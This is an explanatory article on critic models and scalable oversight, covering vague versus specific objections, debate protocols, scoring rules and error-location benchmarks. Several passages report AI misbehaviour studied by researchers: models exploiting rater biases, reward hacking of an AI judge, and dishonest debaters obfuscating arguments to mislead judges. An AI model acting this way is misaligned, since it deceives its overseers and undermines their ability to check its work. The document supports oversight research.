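# Do AI critics locate specific errors or fall back on vague doubts?

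## What a critic model is and what makes an objection specific

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer, then writes objections to the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, but sometimes from the same one. Researchers build critic models because people increasingly have to judge AI work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. Methods that help people supervise such work are called scalable oversight, and asking a model for criticism is one of the simplest.

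How much a critic model helps depends on the kind of objection it writes. If it writes "Line 12 divides by zero when the list is empty," a programmer can check by running the code on an empty list. But "The code could be more robust" applies to nearly every program, and no test could show it to be false. Some terms need to be defined before counting how often critic models write such vague objections.

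### Why people need help with checking

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Nobody reads 722 research manuscripts in a day, but a mathematician can check one sign once somebody has pointed to it.

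Reviewers also miss errors in ordinary work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to review short pieces of model-written code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but they still missed many of the bugs that other contractors had planted.

Missed flaws also affect training. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind that gets high ratings. A flaw that raters overlook doesn't lower an answer's rating, so training doesn't discourage it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that a model could learn to give answers that look good to its raters but are wrong in ways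 that exploit human biases.

Critic models rely on the assumption that confirming an alleged error is easier than finding it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the example of a 50-page proof. Certifying the whole proof may be infeasible, but checking whether one disputed step follows from the previous one is often manageable. They note that a confirmed error shows the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong when the critic finds nothing.

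### What goes in, what comes out, and who reads it

A critic model usually receives a question and an answer and returns text. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on several related tasks: deciding whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique of it, judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer in light of a critique. On the critique task, they forced the model to write something even when the answer was perfect. A critic that must object will also object to correct work, so a filter is necessary, and the first task can serve as one. CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI, returns a list of comments, each tied to a quoted passage of the code.

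*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a critic's objections can support oversight. A human rater can read them, discard the bad ones and then grade the answer. Or they can be used more directly in training, as a reward or as written feedback from which the other model learns. More simply, a programmer can read them before merging a change, or an author before submitting a paper. People can ignore a bad objection, but one used in training will affect the model unless somebody has built in a check.

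### From verdict to witness

Saunders and colleagues included a few artificial tasks, chosen so that judging a critique would be easier than doing the task. One was adding two six-digit numbers. In their example, the question is 505579 + 900050 and the answer given is 1505629. The critique is that the digit at index 6, counting from the right, should be 4. This is correct, since the true sum is 1405629.

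An objection to that answer can stop at any of four levels, and each one leaves the checker with less to do.

| Level | Objection to 1505629 | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. | Redo the whole sum. |
| Location | The sixth digit from the right is wrong. | Redo that column and whatever feeds into it. |
| Reason | The sixth digit should be 4, because the answer adds a carry that does not exist. | Find out whether the fifth column produces a carry. |
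| Witness | The fifth column is 0 + 0 and cannot produce a carry. The sixth is 5 + 9 = 14, so the digit is 4. | Read two columns. |

The critique in the example gives the location of the error and the correct value, but not the reason. This hardly matters for addition, since anyone can supply the missing arithmetic. How much work it takes to get from a location to a witness varies a lot with the task. Another of the artificial tasks asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, and there the location is already the witness. If the critic points to the clause "not g, or f, or a" and the answer has g true and both f and a false, the clause is false and the answer fails. A long proof can take much more work. "Lemma 9 is false" gives a location, but a mathematician might need a week to find the counterexample that would confirm it.

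Marro and colleagues define a witness as something that certifies an error and that a checker can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. Counterexamples, failing tests and internal contradictions all qualify. A checker with a limited budget can then uphold the objection, reject it, or leave it unresolved.

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark in which the critic writes an analysis and then a judgement, but only the judgement is scored directly. One problem asks for the price per razor when razors come in packs of four at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The answer given was 75 cents per razor. The critic objected that the second pack is free, so each razor costs 25 cents, and concluded "incorrect". It would have received the same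 score if it had wrongly blamed the coupon and reached the same verdict.

Another objection to the sum might be that "the carrying may need another look". A checker who takes this seriously has to go through every column. If the checker finds an error, the remark gets some of the credit. But no check can refute the remark, even if the sum is right, because it only suggests looking. The same remark could be made about any sum that involves carrying.

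Such remarks are hard to grade because they are often nearly right. The wrong digit in 1505629 is one too high, which is what a stray carry would produce, so a generous reader may conclude that the critic had spotted the mistake. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for which they rated 951 critiques by hand, mostly of philosophical and political arguments. When a vague critique came close to a good point that the rater already had in mind, it was hard to say how much credit it deserved. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then wrote further text that showed they had not understood it. The rubric is strict about the clearest cases, such as a critique that says only "The position does not justify its claims", which should generally score zero for strength. Saunders and colleagues likewise told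 the people who wrote their training critiques to avoid "This answer could be better".

Vague criticism can hinder a model revising its answer as much as it hinders a human checking one. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contains two critiques of the same wrong solution to a competition problem. After a critique that only called the answer incorrect and suggested revisiting the cases and "Try a different counting approach," the model dropped a sound strategy and made a new mistake. The other critique placed the error in step 5, where two cases both counted k = 0, and included the instruction to subtract 1. With that critique, the model kept steps 1 to 4 and got the answer right. This is one illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often vague advice does harm.

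### Four ways for a critic to fail

With the answer 1505629 still on the table, a critic can go wrong in four ways:

- Missed error: "All seven digits are correct."
- Invented error: "The third digit from the right should be 5." (It should be 6, as the answer has it: 5 + 0, plus a carry from 7 + 5.)
- Nitpick: "The answer has no commas to separate the thousands."
- Vague doubt: "The carrying may need another look."

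A single critique can contain several of these failures, and human critics also fairly often nitpick while missing the real error. The failures are worth distinguishing because they cause different problems. An invented error wastes the checker's time until it is disproved, whereas a vague doubt wastes time and remains unresolved. Nitpicks are accurate but trivial, and how trivial depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues handled this with a severity scale of minor, medium, major and critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one below.

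Missed errors often have a recognisable history. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 85 to 100% of the reviews in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had taken over the answer's own framing and checked against that, when it should have gone back to the problem. On the sum, this would be a critic that accepts the stray carry, works out 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, and passes the 5. (A warning for anyone who reads that paper: its "false positive" is a critic agreeing with a wrong answer, and its "false negative" is a fabricated objection to a correct one. Many readers will expect the reverse.)

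Invented errors are dangerous mainly when the checker can't follow the argument. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A checker can refute the false claim about the third digit in seconds because it is so specific, but might not be able to refute the same sort of claim about a step in an unfamiliar proof unless the critic has to supply a witness that the checker can verify.

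McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on separate questions about whether it missed a severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a "fake problem", their term for an invented error. The form had no question about vague doubts.

### Being unsure and being vague

A critic that is unsure should state its uncertainty. A checker can still examine step 4 if the critic writes "It is 70% likely that step 4 is wrong". The critic's uncertainty is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the errors are real, so over a hundred statements like this one, about seventy of the steps should turn out to be wrong. If only thirty do, the critic is overconfident, and its users know roughly by how much. "This lacks rigour" contains no hedge, but a checker can't test it because it names no step and sets no standard that the answer could meet or miss.

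An estimated probability that an answer is flawed is much more useful than a vague doubt, even if the critic doesn't locate the flaw. Saunders and colleagues turned a model's yes-or-no judgement into a score by dividing the probability it gave to "yes, there is a flaw" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A score of 0.7 doesn't show where the flaw is, but people can test whether such scores are accurate over many answers, and a team short of time can use them to decide which answers an expert should see.

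Counting words like "may", "might" and "could" will not measure vagueness. CriticGPT once reviewed a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called /safedir, but checked only whether the path began with that string. One comment warned that users "could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". A programmer can confirm part of that in a minute by trying a path in /safedir2, which passes the test. Another comment, on the line that opens the file, warned of choices that "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Both comments use "could" and quote a line of code, but only the warning about directory names gives a checker something to try. A format with quoted passages therefore guarantees only that an objection has a location.

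Cooper and colleagues wrote this principle into their rubric, under which "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" receive the same strength score if the reasons behind them are the same, though the difference in confidence may affect a separate correctness score. Counting hedging words would also fail to identify objections that are vague but contain no hedges. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which is about learning experts' criteria from their comments, includes an instruction not to generalise "name the concrete failure case" into "improve rigor". The second phrase is vaguer, but neither contains a hedge. A better test is to ask what someone checking the objection would look at, and what they could find there that would show it to be false.

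### Precision and recall

When a critic's objections can be checked, precision and recall measure how well it does. Precision is the share of its objections that are real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. Suppose a batch of answers contains ten errors. A critic that raises five objections, four of them real errors, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. A critic that raises twenty objections, eight of them real errors, has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%.

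Which critic is better depends on the stakes. If each objection takes ten minutes to check, the cautious critic's objections take 50 minutes and the talkative critic's take 200, so finding the four extra errors takes another 150 minutes. That time is worth spending on pacemaker software but not on a homework sheet. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. They said they did not know which balance would be best for training.

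To measure recall, someone has to know where all the errors are, which is one reason researchers plant them. Measuring precision requires deciding what counts as one objection. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) proposes splitting a critique into the smallest pieces of information that make sense alone and calculating the share that are correct. This makes long critiques comparable, but it also rewards true filler such as "the answer has seven digits". Neither precision nor recall measures whether a critique helps fix the error. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) asks that critiques be accurate and complete, which correspond to precision and recall, and that they also explain how to fix the error.

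Vague doubts make a critic's precision depend on how the evaluator scores them, because no check can mark them true or false. If the cautious critic adds six of them to its five objections, it has still found the same four errors. Its precision stays at 80% if the evaluator leaves the doubts out, but drops to 4 out of 11, or 36%, if they count as failures. If a lenient evaluator counts them as hits because the answers did contain errors, precision rises to 10 out of 11, or 91%.

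## When theory predicts vague doubt and when it justifies it

An evaluator who counts vague doubts as hits mismeasures the critic. If developers then train the critic on those scores, it also becomes vaguer. A small payoff model shows that the reward for vagueness doesn't have to be large for this to happen. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers and a judge who always rules correctly.

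### What a critic earns by being vague

Suppose a critic has noticed something that might be an error. If it names the error, a judge checks the objection, and the critic earns b if the judge upholds it and loses c if the judge rejects it. If the critic stays silent, it earns 0. If it voices a doubt that nobody can settle, it earns v. When the specific objection has probability p of being right, naming the error earns on average

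pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c). If vague doubts earn nothing, the critic should object above that threshold and keep quiet below it. If they earn v, a specific objection has to earn more than v, and the threshold rises to (c + v)/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when v is 0 and 0.6 when v is 0.2.

| Chance that the specific objection is right | What it earns on average | Best choice if v = 0 | Best choice if v = 0.2 |
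|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | Silence | Vague doubt |
| 40% | −0.2 | Silence | Vague doubt |
| 55% | 0.1 | Specific objection | Vague doubt |
| 80% | 0.6 | Specific objection | Specific objection |

The judge loses the objections with a 50 to 60% chance of being right, which were worth hearing. The judge also can no longer take the critic's silence as a sign that it found nothing worth raising. Even a tiny reward for vague doubt has this second effect. At v = 0.01 the threshold hardly moves, but a vague doubt still earns more than silence, so the critic comments on every answer. Raising the penalty for wrong objections makes the problem worse. With c = 3 and v = 0.2, the critic stays vague until it is 80% sure its objection is right.

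Scoring rules can reward vagueness by accident. In the benchmark that Marro and colleagues designed, the answering model wins if the critic accepts its answer or if the judges reject the critic's objection. If the judges can't resolve the objection, the round drops out of the ranking. A dropped round is better for the critic than a lost one, so training a model to climb this ranking could encourage objections that nobody can settle. The benchmark guards against this by requiring a witness for every claim. Even to complain that an answer is too obscure to check, the critic has to name the gap, such as a symbol that the answer uses without defining it.

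Rewarding only the verdict causes a different problem, because the critic isn't penalized for inventing a reason. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that an answer is wrong, but its best guess at the reason has only a 10% chance of being right. A critique that gives this reason scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average if the judge grades only the verdict, but 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 if the judge grades the reason. Under the first rule, inventing a reason may even help the critic if readers find critiques with reasons more convincing. Some developers therefore reward the reason as well.

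A critic can be much surer that an answer is wrong than of why it is wrong, and Saunders and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in their own models. The gap matters for the rest of the theory because p is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that the critic has found the actual fault, so p can be close to zero even when the answer is certainly wrong.

### Why pointing to one step makes judging cheap

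The payoff model assumed that a judge can settle any specific objection. For long arguments, the best support for this assumption comes from research on debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models in a zero-sum game, where they argue against each other in short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving et al. treated this claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting.

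One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Her opponent, Bob, can make her split the claim until the mistake is in plain view:

1. Alice says that four of the primes lie in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob disputes 9–16.
2. Alice says that one lies in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob disputes 13–16.
3. Alice says that one lies in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16.
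4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15.

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Sixteen numbers took four rounds because each round halves what is left. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds, and one of a million steps takes about twenty. The same method works for any step-by-step calculation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

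Irving and colleagues proved their main result for debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computation. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names the place where it goes wrong, and the judge checks only that place. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. To grade a model's draft of a long contract, for instance, a human rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences. However, Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. This takes a lot of writing for some tasks, and such an argument may not exist for others.

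In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show how little the judge has to read. In a computation made of 1,024 logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads 13 bits: ten to learn which gate Bob means, one for the output Alice claimed, and two for the gate's inputs. If Bob said only that some gate was faulty, the judge might have to check all 1,024. This proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the faulty gate.

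Many steps in real arguments are matters of opinion, and the 2023 protocols allow for this. Suppose a model is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study as badly designed. It must estimate what fraction of human raters would agree, say three in four. If the other model disputes the estimate, raters judge that study, and the reviewing model loses if the fraction who agree is too far from three in four. The number of raters needed depends on how much the final conclusion could shift when such estimates are slightly off.

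### Holding an evasive debater to one meaning

Halving works only if Alice's claims don't change. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded with a stricter format, in which each debater lists claims, the opponent objects to particular ones, and the next round deals with a single objection.

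Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. Suppose one argues that a drug works because most patients improved. "Improved" could mean that they felt better than before, which is true but would also happen with a placebo. It could also mean that they did better than patients on a placebo, which would support the conclusion but is false. A debater who hasn't said which meaning applies can use the first when the opponent disputes that patients improved, and the second when the opponent disputes that their improvement shows the drug works.

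Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything said since. If the copy and the debater give the statement the same meaning, the opponent knows which part of the argument to attack. Otherwise, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy with language models, because deleting the later messages from a model's input has the same effect as saving a copy.

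The same method should work on a vague critic. If a critic says that the carrying in a sum may need another look, we can separately ask several copies of it which column they mean. If they had found a real mistake, they should name the same column. Naming different columns, or none, suggests that the critic hadn't found a specific mistake. But an honest critic can also be unable to say where a mistake is, and the case for vague doubt is strongest then.

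### When an honest critic can't find the bad step

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which one, they could also factor the number, which is extremely hard.

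It is possible to know that a number has factors without knowing what they are. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. A critic who uses this test has good evidence against the conclusion but doesn't know where the opposing argument fails. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA case would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could persuade the judge that such a test is much easier to verify than a claim about all possible factors.

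The physics problems worried the researchers more, because they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying, and the results looked like honest arguments. The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A with an even chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, and if A is true, only the second is. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds in all, there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

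The halving procedure still takes Bob to a single step in ten rounds, but here he has to guess at every round, so his chance of ending at the false step is 1 in 1,024. In the payoff model with b = 1 and c = 1, his average payoff from a specific objection would be −0.998. Under a rule that forbids doubts that don't name a step, he would stay silent and the false conclusion would stand.

A dishonest critic can say the same thing about a sound argument. If the argument depends on all of its 1,024 steps, the critic can claim that there is probably a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears one side say that the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore and the other say that it isn't. Spot checks hardly help, because checking 50 steps at random will find a single false one only about 5% of the time. One of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out already had around 30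 claims with less than half of it expanded. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

To break the tie, the judge needs a reason to think that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. An expert may have such a reason, but it may rest on experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a lay judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

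For robust arguments, a critic may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a single untrusted model can convince a judge who makes only a few checks, as long as the result doesn't change when a small share of the answers it relies on are wrong. If only errors in more than 5% of the steps can overturn a result, then a false result must contain at least that many, and 60 random checks will miss them all less than 5% of the time. The full protocol also has to stop the model from lying about what the steps were. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. These methods don't help with a proof in which every step is essential.

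### Paying for a stated probability

A critic who can't locate the error can still state a probability, and an evaluator can reward the critic according to what turns out to be true. One way to do this is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer has an error and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a critic believes, correctly, that there is a 70% chance of an error:

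| Stated probability | Score if there is an error | Score if there is none | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The critic does best by stating what it believes, which makes the scoring rule "proper". An evaluator could set the critic's reward at 0.25 minus the score. The honest critic then earns 0.04 on average, and a critic that is rightly 99% sure earns about 0.24, even if neither can point to a specific step. "This may need another look" contains no number to put into the formula. If the evaluator reads it as 50%, the reward is 0 whatever the outcome, the same as for silence, so v in the payoff model is again 0.

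The critic's reward has to account for how common errors are. If 10% of answers contain an error, a critic that always outputs a 10% chance of error gets an average score of 0.09 without reading any of them. This looks like skill against a baseline of 0.25, the score for always outputting 50%. A baseline of 0.09 would reward the critic only for telling good answers from bad ones.

Barnes and Christiano found that their debates needed a proper scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore trained debaters to maximise a score based on how much the evidence favoured one over the other, which amounts to scoring each by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This penalises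 misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. The average Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.0196 for the honest debater and 0.0200 for the dishonest one, while the average logarithmic penalties are 0.098 and 0.184. The difference is important in long arguments, where a small chance of error at each step can decide the matter.

Both rules have the same weakness, which is that somebody must eventually find out whether the answer was wrong. That is easy when there is an answer key, but people want help from critics mainly when there isn't one.

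### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test a critic's probabilities without settling the whole question. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination, but doesn't have to identify the false one. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and a human judges the claim reached in the final round.

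Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error and whether she named its direction correctly. Before the last round there is no human verdict, so the rules compare Bob's estimates with each other. If he gave a claim a 30% chance in one round, his estimates for its supporting subclaims in the next round should imply about 30%.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 25% chance of being false and says that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. If he treated the subclaims as independent, he would have to allow a 32% chance that all four were true. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that Bob has underestimated its chance of being true. She will probably be right, but he will be only 25 percentage points off. If she then hides the error among four further subclaims, he will be off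 by about 6. Her reward shrinks as his error does, so obfuscation doesn't benefit her.

Bob has won without locating an error, but his doubt differs from a vague one because Alice can punish it. If he gives a low probability to a subclaim that she knows to be solid, she can choose that subclaim and gain from his mistake. In code review, Bob would estimate where bugs are likely and Alice would answer with tests. If the code fails in a way that neither can find, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims, and she can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

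The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Cutting the probability of each supporting study by 5 percentage points can lower the probability of the majority verdict by at most 20 points. A correct proof with twenty essential steps, by contrast, is unstable. If Bob gives each step a 5% chance of being false and says that no two are ever false together, the conclusion has no chance of being true, although each of his estimates is only 5 points off.

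Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument if she has no stable way to present it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

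The results also hold only on average over many questions, so they don't guarantee a correct ruling on any particular one. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof shows only that good estimates exist. It constructs them using the true answers, so training would have to find them some other way. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

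In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. This seems right for arguments in which every step is essential, since the protocol does not cover them.

Training experiments have given mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Google DeepMind's alignment team, tested ordinary debate on mathematics problems with known answers. When the team trained a single model on an AI judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The team reports that training two models to debate before the judge reduced this problem. The first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning went badly. In *When Debate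 Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on multiple-choice questions about long texts, with rewards that followed the theory closely. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the theory guarantees and how training changes a model, rather than to the models being too small.

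## Benchmarks with the faulty step marked

Judging a debate takes little effort because a critic points to one step. To test whether language models can find the faulty step, researchers need answers in which someone has already marked it. The best-known early collection of marked steps came from work on training models, and the tests followed later.

### How people labelled 800,000 steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of teaching a model to recognise good solutions to mathematics problems. In outcome supervision, the model learns only whether each solution's final answer was right, while in process supervision it learns which steps were right. A computer can check final answers against a key, but the researchers needed people to check the steps.

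The labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written one step per line, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. One problem concerned a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution called the numerator x and the denominator 3x − 7, and correctly reached 5x = 6x − 14. If the next line had been "x = 7", the labellers would have marked it negative, and the labels used in training would have stopped there.

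The resulting data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When selecting solutions for labelling, Lightman and colleagues favoured those that their current model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so human labels were likely to improve it. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from the phase that selected solutions this way. In a smaller experiment, where the large model supplied the labels instead of people, this method was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

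A model trained on such labels is called a process reward model. After each step it outputs the probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If the four steps of a solution get 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.17. The low value for step 3 indicates that the step is probably wrong, but not what might be wrong with it.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of a set of test problems. On recent exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, process supervision got 72.9% right, outcome supervision 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%. Step labels therefore help in picking good answers, but these results don't measure how often the lowest-scored step is the wrong one. A model can pick the one good solution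 out of a hundred while misplacing the errors in the rest.

The models of 2023 are long out of date, and the method has since been extended. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions automatic labels, reward models for agents that use tools, and step checkers trained with formal verification software instead of people. It also objects to the whole approach because a process reward model is itself a learned judge, which another model can learn to fool. It proposes having ordinary code check each step against a declared type instead. This is harder to fool, but it can only catch mistakes that a type declaration rules out.

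### Cheaper labels and what they measure

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaces human labellers by having a model finish the solution many times from the end of each step. If the model reaches the known answer in 12 of 16 attempts from the end of step 3, but in only one from the end of step 4, then step 4 probably contains a mistake.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to models that write software tests. The method labels a first step good if it scores at least 0.5, and usually judges a later step by comparing its score with that of the steps before it. People who checked 450 of these labels by hand changed 46, about 10%. Because they were correcting existing labels, they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

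This procedure measures whether a step is likely to lead to the right answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is true. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for errors in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found errors in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH data set that Lightman and colleagues used, 32.2% for the harder OlympiadBench, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. If continuations often recover from a false step, the procedure will label it good. It can also label a sound step bad because the model can't finish the problem from there.

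Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model completes the solutions. A stronger model should recover from more mistakes, so its labels would mark more faulty steps as correct. A reward model trained on these labels may then drift towards predicting whether the final answer will be correct, although its output still looks like a judgement of each step.

Another cheap option is to ask a language model for the labels directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions by searching documents. The model's labels matched the research team's 84% of the time on a sample of 50 runs. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of reasoning. The paper attributes the low score for reasoning to the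 fact that whether a thought adds "new useful information" is a matter of opinion, and such steps made up only 10% of the audit. Still, the labels were most reliable for answers, which are the easiest steps to check without them.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench directly tests whether a critic can locate an error. It has 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from the four data sets above. The critic must return the number of the first step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Asking only for the first error avoids having to judge later steps that build on it. If step 3 finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, and step 4 correctly doubles it to get 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is right.

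In one example, the problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution numbers its steps from 0:

- Step 0 states that the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208°.
- Step 2 claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ).

The correct response is 2, because cos(180° − θ) is the negative of cos θ. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, gave that response and included a counterexample with θ = 30°, where cos 150° has the opposite sign to cos 30°. The benchmark would have given it the same credit for the number 2 alone.

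Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics, then to a fourth and a fifth if necessary, until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 48% of the faulty ones, compared with 80% of the correct ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the errors whose location is disputed, and a critic may do worse on those than its score suggests.

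The score is called F1, but it isn't the usual combination of precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on the faulty solutions and c on the correct ones:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

To count as right on a faulty solution, the critic has to name the exact step. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a critic can't make up for failing one group by doing well on the other. The Omni-MATH part of the benchmark shows why this is needed, since it has 759 faulty solutions and only 241 correct ones. Here are three imaginary critics:

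| Critic | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Share of all 1,000 right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 70% | 0% | 53.1% | 0% |
| Nearly always objects | 70% | 10% | 55.5% | 17.5% |
| Objects selectively | 50% | 70% | 54.8% | 58.3% |

The critic that nearly always reports an error judges a slightly larger share of all solutions correctly than the selective critic does. But it reports errors in nine out of ten correct solutions, and its F1 is less than a third of the selective critic's.

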